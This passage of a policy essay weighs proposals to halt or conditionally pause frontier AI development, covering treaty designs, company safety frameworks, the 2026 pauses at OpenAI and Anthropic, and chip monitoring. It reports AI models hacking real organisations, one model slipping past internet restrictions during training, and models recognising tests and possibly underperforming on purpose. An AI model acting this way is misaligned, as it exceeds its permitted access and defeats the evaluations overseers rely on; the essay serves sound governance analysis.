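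The agreement would have no end date, and none of its fifteen articles sets a condition for ending the halt. The council would review the agreement every three years. A state could leave with twelve months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its registered chips. MIRI concedes that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this, and that the agreement would sacrifice some of AI's benefits and America's technological lead.

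### Four trajectories and three rejections

Six months earlier, Barnett and Scher, who also co-wrote the draft, had compared a halt with its alternatives. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rates each on four dangers.

| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt: countries build the means to stop AI development, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
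| US national project: the US government races to superintelligence | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch: companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage: rivals hold each other back by threatening to wreck AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means that some harmful state of affairs, such as a worldwide dictatorship, becomes permanent.

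A national project would have to keep its lead, guard its secrets and avoid a war with China while solving alignment in a hurry. Barnett and Scher expect it to fail at alignment, in which case winning the race would gain the United States nothing. They think light-touch regulation cannot last, because governments will not leave a technology of such military importance to private companies. While it lasted, companies would probably release very capable models openly, and terrorists could use them to develop biological weapons, which are easier to make than to defend against. MIRI adds in its *Summary* of April 2026 that light-touch regulation does nothing about loss of control. Mutual sabotage might slow AI development, but only as long as each side could see the other's projects and disrupt them in time, and it could start the war it was meant to prevent.

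These ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who already favoured a halt and seem to assume that it would hold, though they list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks. An agreement that allows air strikes on other countries' data centres doesn't obviously deserve a "low" rating for the risk of war, at least if one of those countries has nuclear weapons.

The four trajectories also leave out most of the middle ground, such as an agreed slowdown or a strict licensing system. Alongside the draft agreement, MIRI objects to licensing on the grounds that regulators don't know how to align a superintelligence either. If that is right, an honest regulator would have to refuse every licence for a model that might become one, which would amount to a halt. The objection is weaker for the next model or two, because a regulator might be able to judge their dangers.

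### What has to be true about the risk

The case for a halt depends on three beliefs about the risk, and on the practical belief that countries could agree on a halt and enforce it. One of the three is that catastrophe is likely by default. MIRI holds a strong form of this belief and expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. Many of its allies probably put the risk lower.

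Supporters must also believe that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model. If developers could predict this reliably, states could let them train up to a known limit, and years of useful progress might be possible before anyone reached it.

The third belief is that safety methods will not arrive in time. Several companies hope to speed up alignment research by having AI do it. If that works, a short pause might be enough. MIRI doubts it will, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and systems strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to trust with the job. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher complains that a plan to outrun China leaves only a couple of months for all the safety problems. MIRI grants that automated alignment research might work if companies were far more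 careful than they are today, but it objects to betting everyone's lives on that. Good results from automated safety research would therefore weaken the case for a halt more than a somewhat lower estimate of the overall risk would.

### Why not pause later, and would five years do?

MIRI's draft agreement comes with a reply to the many people who would accept a halt eventually but think it is too early for one. Nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, so a government that waits for the last safe moment is likely to miss it. In the meantime, chips will spread to more places and states may build secret data centres. Both would make a later halt harder to check.

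MIRI's most important reason for haste is that a halt on training works only if dangerous models don't exist yet. Once a model can do serious harm just by running, or can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors must control how people use it as well as what developers train. That is much harder, because inspectors can distinguish training from ordinary use more easily than harmful use from harmless use.

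This argument has grown stronger since MIRI made it, but it now also counts against the draft. In 2025, MIRI could say that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. Since then, Anthropic has described how much of its development work it gives to AI systems. If a halt left such models in unrestricted use, people could use them to find better training methods that fit under the ceiling. By MIRI's reasoning, a halt that began now would need some control over the use of existing models, so it would intrude more on ordinary users than the 2025 text suggests.

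MIRI says a five-year pause "might reduce risk substantially compared to the current race" but might also be too short. It wants an agreement that can last for decades because experts disagree so widely about how hard alignment is, though it does not firmly claim that alignment will take that long. Leaders could end the agreement sooner if things went well. MIRI also expects governments to need at least several years to deal with other problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Barnett and Scher go further and write of a halt lasting "years, decades, or centuries" if necessary.

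What happens when countries disagree may matter more than the halt's planned length. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China must both consent to raising the training limits, so either could keep the halt going. If the halt instead had a fixed term that both had to renew, either could end it by refusing to renew.

### When a halt would end

A halt "until safety is shown" needs a way to decide when safety has been shown. Without one, the halt could become permanent by accident, as its critics fear. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for models in eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none specifies when its purpose is achieved and the treaty ends. Most deal only with how a state may leave early.

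The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its ban after "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in". MIRI suggests requiring a consensus that alignment methods work and a record of solving alignment problems over several years. It would also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to continue development.

Requiring consensus lets experts weigh evidence that nobody foresaw when the states signed. But somebody has to choose the experts and decide how many may dissent. Suppose the share of researchers who see at least a 10 percent chance of disaster fell from about half, as in the AI Impacts survey, to a tenth. Some governments would call that a consensus and others would not. Many of the experts would also have money or careers at stake. Finke adds that governments may not want to bind themselves to a council that weighs risks differently, for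 instance by caring less about unemployment.

A measurable standard avoids the argument over who counts as an expert, but companies would have a strong incentive to meet it without making their systems safe. Finke describes a safety trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of an AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. The researchers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that used the first trial as its standard would have lifted the halt for this system, even though it failed the public trial.

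A deeper weakness of any such test is that researchers could run it only on models that the halt allows. MIRI expects the worst problems to appear only in much stronger models, so even a perfect record below the ceiling might be weak evidence about the safety of superintelligence. A theory of why a method will keep working as models grow could get around this, but Barnett and Scher say the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap to one. Without such a theory, the coalition would have to raise the ceiling in small steps and study the models at each step. Finke expects gradual increases of this kind, and MIRI's idea of an international project is also consistent with them. The halt would then end as very slow, supervised development, and its last stage would carry some risk whatever the entry test had been.

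Finke recommends a five-year agreement and leaves the choice of test to a new organisation, which would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits during that time. If the signatories could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also leave with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. More governments might sign such an agreement than would sign MIRI's, but it would not be a halt until safety is shown, because training could resume if the signatories merely failed to agree. Supporters of a halt would do better to combine the two approaches by requiring developers to pass published tests before a council considers raising the ceiling, and allowing the council to refuse even then.

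### Reaching this position at 10 percent

MIRI argues that people don't need to share its pessimism to support a halt, because even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. It points out that governments demand strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, such as those in the nuclear industry. But governments mostly license nuclear reactors instead of banning them, so the comparison supports strict rules more clearly than it supports a halt.

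Whether someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent should want a halt depends on where that risk comes from. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that Ana sees a one-in-ten chance that alignment is so hard that every project using present methods would fail, and thinks that otherwise ordinary care is enough. Ben thinks alignment is manageable, but that companies in a hurry have a one-in-ten chance of getting it fatally wrong. A strict regulator might cut Ben's risk from 10 percent to 2, and a halt might cut it to 1. The same regulator might cut Ana's risk only to 9 percent, because in the case she fears, no company could succeed under any supervision. A halt might cut it to 4 percent, allowing for the chance that the halt breaks down. Compared with regulation, a halt lowers Ben's risk by one more percentage point and Ana's by five.

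So Ana can reach MIRI's position even though she puts the risk at 10 percent, as long as she shares its other two beliefs, about prediction and safety methods arriving too late. But she has more reason than a pessimist to worry about the halt's downside, because she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it would needlessly delay cures and other benefits. Simply shortening the halt wouldn't solve this, because five years would probably not be enough if alignment is as hard as she fears. A five-year halt would mainly help if the problem turned out to be difficult but soluble within that time.

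Ana needs a halt that can last for decades but ends early if researchers find that alignment is easy. Someone at 90 percent could accept an exit test that is almost impossible to pass, because they think the halt is very likely to be necessary. Ana could not accept PauseAI's demand for a guarantee, because developers might be unable to give one even if alignment proved easy.

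## Pausing only when a test or an incident shows danger

Ana expects ordinary care to be enough in nine out of ten futures, and in those a halt would give up more than it gained. She would lose less with a conditional pause, because developers could keep training stronger models and would stop only when a test or an incident showed that the next one might be dangerous.

Under this policy, a developer or regulator first names a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. It then chooses tests for that capability and states which safeguards a model with the capability would need, such as security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing the model. If the tests find the capability before the safeguards are ready, training stops until they are. (Researchers say that a model "fails" the test when it shows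 the dangerous capability.) An incident can also trigger a pause. For example, a model that has broken into a real company has shown that it has the capability.

### A compromise from 2023

Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, one of the idea's early advocates, would have preferred something stricter. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if developers built very advanced AI soon and much as they were doing. If everyone had shared his views, the world would have paused at once and stopped building more of the chips for large training runs. The pause would have lasted until it was clear how to go a little further at negligible risk, and then begun again, perhaps for decades.

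Karnofsky did not expect everyone to share his views, and he feared that a campaign for a full pause would produce a partial one. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. Or a ban might cover large training runs but not better algorithms and additional chips, so that progress would be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He saw a compromise in responsible scaling policies, in which a company says in advance under what conditions it would stop. Someone who finds the danger far-fetched can accept such a policy, because if they are right the company will never have to stop. He also thought regulation would be necessary and should be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. The compromise suited both companies better than an immediate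 pause would have, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

In the forum debate of the same year, supporters of a conditional pause argued that a later pause would also be more useful. Researchers could spend it studying models that were close to dangerous, and clearer evidence of danger might persuade governments to make it longer. Supporters also argued that no company would have to give up anything it was already doing. One suggestion was to test whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help, and to pause once it managed 80 percent of the necessary steps with 80 percent reliability.

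### Making rivals stop too

A pause at one company achieves little if a competitor trains a similar model a month later. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, therefore proposes that all frontier developers stop related work whenever one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous capability. The company whose model failed the test would stop training it and any similar models, and would hold back releases and related research papers. The others would do the same as soon as they heard. The first company would isolate the model, find out why it failed and build safeguards. Work would resume once the model met a safety standard, which Alaga and Schuett suggest setting higher than the one it failed.

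They describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Who makes companies comply | Who decides when work resumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer | Money and prestige may outweigh the pressure |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through a contract with penalties | The developers together | It may break competition law, and a company can pay the penalty and carry on |
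| Shared auditor | One auditor that tests every company's models | The auditor | Companies may not want to give one auditor so much power |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator, on an auditor's advice | Laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them |

Alaga and Schuett thought that the shared auditor came closest to being both desirable and feasible, and that governments should eventually make the scheme compulsory. They saw competition law as the largest obstacle. European law prohibits anticompetitive agreements between companies. American law prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade, and American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Companies could lower the legal risk by making separate promises without discussing them, or by letting an auditor pass on news of a failed test.

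A company could also set off a trigger dishonestly, either to hold its competitors back when it is in the lead or to catch up when it has fallen behind. Alaga and Schuett did not settle how dangerous a model must be before everyone stops, which they considered one of the hardest questions in the scheme.

### What the companies promise

The industry ended up with something close to the voluntary version. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI, and the median was 18 percent.

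One criterion was whether a company would stop development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. No company scored above 50 percent on it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the top score, and the other eight scored 25 percent or less. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds, but did not address withdrawing models already in use. Meta would stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous model might not count if other models could do the same damage. xAI wrote only that it "may" shut a system down temporarily. Most frameworks used similarly loose wording, and final authority usually rested with the company's own executives.

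These scores measure documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. The low totals partly reflect how new the field is compared with aviation. The scores on stopping are harder to excuse, because a company can clearly promise to stop without new science, even if it needs new science to know when to stop.

Several companies also tie their duties to what their rivals do. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both let the company judge its safeguards against competitors' practices, so it could relax its requirements if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Google DeepMind added a similar provision in the third version of its framework. This has some logic, because one careful company prevents little harm if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere without safeguards. But when companies judge themselves against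 one another, a single lapse can lower the standard for all of them.

California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A court could do little to enforce a promise that the company "may consider" pausing, and the company can still rewrite it.

### What is left of Anthropic's promise

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Anthropic originally wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities outran its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the policy as a public commitment not to train models capable of catastrophic harm without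 adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, argues that if one developer paused while others moved on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

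Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving what its policy calls a "highly capable" model. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, and it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In other situations, it "would strongly consider pausing" but does not promise to. Anthropic is therefore free to continue in what is probably the most likely situation, where several companies have similarly capable models and at least one of them can't show that its models are safe.

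The change angered people who had relied on the old promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about the new version, concedes that it was easy to think Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One reader replied that the company's employees had said so explicitly more than a dozen times. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company should not have made a commitment it wasn't ready to keep, but prefers an open retreat to a silent one. He also notes that Karnofsky, one of the people who proposed the 2023 compromise, advocated the changes.

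In November 2026 Anthropic reached one of its own thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. The company counts this threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. In the policy's example, compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would bring two such gains in one year, or 81-fold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

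Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop if it reached such a threshold without the required safeguards. The new policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, checks on the models' alignment and a risk report that outsiders review. The threshold also helps define "highly capable", so reaching it could trigger the two promises to delay, but only if Anthropic had good evidence about its competitors. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to show that nobody else was close.

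### OpenAI's interruptions

OpenAI stopped part of its training twice within three months in 2026. One of the two triggers for the first stop was the July incident, in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then let work resume piece by piece.

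The other trigger was a threshold in OpenAI's framework. On 7 August the company determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Astra was not involved in the July incident. OpenAI said it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

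OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this later stage of training, a model learns from attempting tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers gathered evidence from smaller ones. Many other Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research due to move first.

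OpenAI used the interruption to cut risky work off from the internet and to extend its automated monitoring. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are now supposed to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

Anthropic did not join the pause. Days before OpenAI's announcement, it had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet on 30 July Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a discovery at either company could have stopped similar work at both.

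The second interruption followed an incident on 20 September. During a training run, an OpenAI model got past restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, a news report that quotes the company's account, says OpenAI stopped the run and decided never to resume training that model. It then paused all other training, testing and operation that involved tools for its most capable models. This pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences further. On 28 September the company also halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

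OpenAI showed that a company will interrupt valuable training at short notice while a competitor carries on. But the interruptions were partial, and OpenAI itself decided when it had done enough. It is also debatable whether OpenAI kept its framework's promise to halt development at the critical threshold. Some Astra training continued under tighter security, but the promise covered models that had crossed the threshold, and OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra might have done so.

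### Anthropic's delay

In late November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that no safety or security incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the delay. Anthropic had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training, and needed time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

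The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Smaller research projects continued. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models because they did not meet its standards and limited internal use of another while testing continued. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

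Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models generally trail by six to twelve months. But six weeks is very short compared with the years that supporters of a halt have in mind.

A strict conditional pause would not have begun here, because no test had failed and no incident had occurred. The delay is in one respect closer to what supporters of a halt want, since Anthropic decided that its safeguards should be ready before training started. But Anthropic also set the standard for those safeguards, and will itself judge in January whether they meet it.

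### Whether the warning would come in time

For a conditional pause to work, the danger must appear in a weaker form before it becomes catastrophic, tests must detect it, and the developer must then stop training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent without a pause, and that a pause removes the danger completely if it begins in time. If tests detect 80 percent of dangerous models, and developers pause after 80 percent of those detections, the pause happens in 64 percent of the cases that need it, and the remaining risk is 3.6 percent. If tests detect only half of dangerous models, the remaining risk is 6 percent. To get it below 1 percent, the detection and pause rates would both have to be about 95 percent.

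The hacking incidents of 2026 are evidence that danger can arrive in stages. Models broke into real organisations before they could cause anything close to a catastrophe, which gave companies a chance to respond. The incidents are less reassuring about a model that pursues its own aims, which might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. They also don't rule out the problem MIRI raises, that nobody will recognise the last safe moment.

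Developers could allow for this uncertainty by stopping well before the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy tried to do this with a safety buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. The company dropped this requirement in October 2024, saying that the science of testing was too immature to predict confidently how large a buffer should be. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also admits that in one area its tests had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

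Faster progress uses up any fixed buffer sooner. At the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, developers would use up a sixfold buffer in about ten months, or in about five if progress were twice as fast. A company that expects the rate of progress to double should therefore test more often or stop earlier.

Tests may also become less able to detect danger. Models sometimes write during a test that they may be in one, and Anthropic's own policy warns that AI may become increasingly able "to detect and manipulate testing". Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better, but the more often a model suspects one, the less its good behaviour reveals about what it would do when it saw no sign of a test.

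The problem is worse for alignment tests than for capability tests. An alignment test examines what a model tends to do, so a model that recognises the test can pass by behaving well. To dishonestly pass a test of what it can do, a capable model would have to do badly on purpose. Triggers based on hacking or weapons skills are therefore more robust, though not immune. As models get better at recognising tests, passing either kind becomes weaker evidence of safety, though failing remains strong evidence of danger. A rule that stops training only after a failure would then miss more and more dangerous models. It would be safer to require developers to make a positive case that a model is safe, but that shifts the burden of proof to them and brings the policy most of the way to a halt.

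Incidents are harder to dismiss than test results, but they tend to come to light late. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion into its systems about a week before OpenAI publicly attributed it to OpenAI's models, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 past test runs. Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Google's case, like a similar one at Meta, happened during tests of hacking ability. Alaga and Schuett warned in 2023 that trying to draw out a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous.

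The last assumption, that the developer will stop, has mixed support. OpenAI did stop, and said that doing so greatly set back its frontier research. Anthropic removed its promise to stop nine months before it announced reaching an important threshold, although it later delayed training voluntarily. In both cases, the company that would lose money from a pause also decided whether one was necessary. Embedded evaluators could at least tell the public when a company had ignored its own trigger for pausing.

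### What defenders of the trigger reply

Defenders answer that a conditional pause requires very little agreement. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 percent thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. An immediate pause has never had comparable support inside the industry. Karnofsky hoped that once people accepted that some conditions would justify a pause, they could revise those conditions.

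They also point out that a trigger has almost no downside if the danger never comes. Suppose Ana thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the trigger will fire and start a five-year pause. Her expected delay is six months, compared with five years if a halt of the same length starts today. Testing and monitoring do take resources even if nothing happens, as OpenAI's 20 percent shows, and there will be false alarms. For someone with Ana's beliefs, these drawbacks are still small compared with those of a halt. The shorter expected delay matters less to someone who thinks the trigger is almost certain to fire, because it would mainly postpone the pause.

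This wide support may not last once a real case arises, however. People can agree to stop at "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities while disagreeing about which capabilities those are. A promise to stop is also easy to make while the danger is distant, but much harder to keep once a company and its competitors are close to the threshold. Anthropic's promise lasted less than two and a half years. A government that wanted companies to obey a trigger would do better to write it into law early, before any company knows that it will be the first to stop, and to let someone outside the companies decide when the trigger has been met.

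## Preparing the means to pause without deciding to use them

A law that sets the conditions for a pause achieves little if nobody can stop the training or check that it has stopped. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies issued *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking for the means to do both. Its only request is that the US government support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The employees wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than people can understand or control them. They argued that society may then need "the option to buy time", but that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

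Nolan reported that more than 1,200 people had signed by the day after publication, and Willison (2026) counts 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories include Dario Amodei and four other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* points out that they did not call for a pause or propose slowing today's models. They also did not name an event that should start a slowdown.

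OpenAI and Anthropic responded favorably but cautiously. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement on the need for such tools, including the ability to slow frontier development. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply.

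The signatories disagree about a good deal. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments they left on the site. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become sprawling. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes this range of views to the wording, which let people sign without believing that the time to slow down had come or endorsing any particular view of the risk.

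### What an unused option is worth

Preparing for a pause doesn't require predicting that one will be needed, just as a landlord can install a fire escape without predicting a fire. The value of this preparation is the chance that a pause will be needed, times the harm it would then avert, minus the cost of building and maintaining the ability to pause.

Ana thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that alignment is too hard for present methods. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pause begun in time would prevent catastrophe in three out of ten such cases. Having the option to pause then lowers her probability of catastrophe by 3 percentage points (0.1 × 0.3). Suppose she also counts the system's expense, its false alarms and the chance that somebody abuses it as equivalent to half a percentage point of extra risk. This is a large allowance, since half a percent of everyone alive is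 about 40 million people, but by her estimate the option still has a net benefit equivalent to a 2.5-point reduction in risk.

This calculation assumes that the warning comes when preparation can help. Suppose governments need two years to build the tools for a pause, but only three months to use tools they already have. If the warning comes three years before the danger, they can start building then and will lose little by not having prepared. If it comes one month before, even a prepared government will be too late. Preparation changes the outcome only when the warning comes between three months and two years ahead. If half of all warnings fall in that window, the option averts 1.5 points, for a net benefit of 1 point. If only one in six does, the net benefit is zero.

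Faster AI progress would probably give governments less warning of danger. That makes it riskier to put off building the means to pause, but more warnings would also come too late even for a government that had prepared. A policy of preparing therefore depends on good tests for danger as much as a conditional pause does, and a government gains a lot by cutting the time it needs to start a pause from three months to one.

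### What would have to exist

A pause requires someone with the legal power to order a company to stop training. The United States improvised something related in June 2026, when it used export controls to ban Anthropic's Claude Fable. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, the podcast host Shapira welcomed the ban as proof that governments can act, although he thought officials had handled it "like a clown show". Another speaker on the programme worried that unstructured intervention looks selective and almost vengeful. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are an awkward basis for stopping a company from training a model in its own country. A law written for the purpose could specify who decides, on what evidence, and how a company can appeal.

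*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a report on what a pause would require, co-written by a member of PauseAI, gives the most detailed account of the rest. It proposes that every high-performance chip receive an identifier at the factory. A registry would record the chip's owner, location and declared use, so a chip registered to one laboratory would trigger an alarm if it sent a signal from another region.

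Companies that rent out computing power would check the identity and purpose of large customers and report suspicious requests, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Such duties can be enforced with large fines. In 2024, US authorities fined TD Bank $1.3 billion for failing to carry out its anti-money-laundering duties. Inspectors would visit data centres, and the law would protect employees who report violations. Governments would also have to agree on the compute threshold above which the rules apply.

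| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 megawatts | Smaller, disguised or underground sites | Usable now, without the other country's consent |
| Electricity records | Large, constant loads | The difference between AI and other heavy users; sites with their own generators | Usable now where utilities cooperate |
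| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Secret sites and false declarations | Small projects with few staff | Usable now, but depends on legal protection |
| Chip registry | New chips, from factory to data centre | Chips sold before it began, and some thefts | Feasible soon, because few companies make the chips |
| Checks on cloud customers | People renting large amounts of compute | Developers that own their chips | Banking offers a working model |
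| On-site inspection | What the chips at a declared site are doing | Undeclared sites | Possible now with the host's consent; automated checks are less mature |
| Licences in chip software | Use beyond a permitted amount | Forged licences and expert tampering | Could take under a year |
| Tamper-proof modules on chips | Use beyond a limit, with little need for trust | Large runs split into many small ones | Several years of research |

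### How well inspectors could see

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides chip monitoring into three tasks: watching the chips at known sites, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. It also considers which task would become impossible first as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

According to one analysis, monitoring known sites is manageable. Inspectors would have continuing access to the chips, cameras would record any interference, and instruments would measure power use and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared computation to check that the results match. If doubts remained, the operator could cut the power to the whole building. The analysis is purely technical and does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

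Tracking new chips also looks feasible. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of those chips. In the worst case, governments could stop production. According to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, ASML's machines already have remote kill switches, mainly for use if Taiwan is invaded.

A pause would be hardest to enforce at hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace all but roughly a million of the rest. Epoch AI has located the data centres that house only 15 percent of all the chips, but it looked only for large, visible ones.

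Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which is unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test on a sample of satellite images, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones.

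Electricity records have similar limits. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide probably draw more than 10 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power day and night. A search for sites drawing a hundredth as much would include millions of ordinary American businesses. Monitoring a site's internet traffic helps little, because the distinctive traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from an underground site, but only if inspectors already know roughly where to put them.

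Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 or more H100s are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, but that even a hidden site with 100,000 can't be completely ruled out. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public data, so intelligence agencies may do better. Most existing proposals still focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones.

Controls inside the chips could reduce the need for inspectors, but the versions that could be deployed quickly are weak. Chip software could require a new licence after a set number of operations, even on a computer with no internet connection, but MIRI cautions that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. Limiting the bandwidth between chips, to stop anyone combining them into a large cluster, looks less promising since researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2025 that training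 can work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth it used to need.

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed replacing the chips that can train frontier models. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that factories would stop making these chips for perhaps ten years and instead make chips suited only to running existing models. Adopting the plan would begin a long pause, but a government could pay for the design work now and decide later whether to adopt it.

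### Setting the limit by breakout time

Proposals differ widely on how much compute a training run may use. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set a ceiling, ranging from MIRI's 10²⁴ operations to 10²⁷ in ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*. The highest would allow a run twice the size of Grok 4's. Al Ramiah and colleagues set the ceiling at 10²⁵ and suggest that experts lower it whenever a developer matches an earlier model's test results with less compute.

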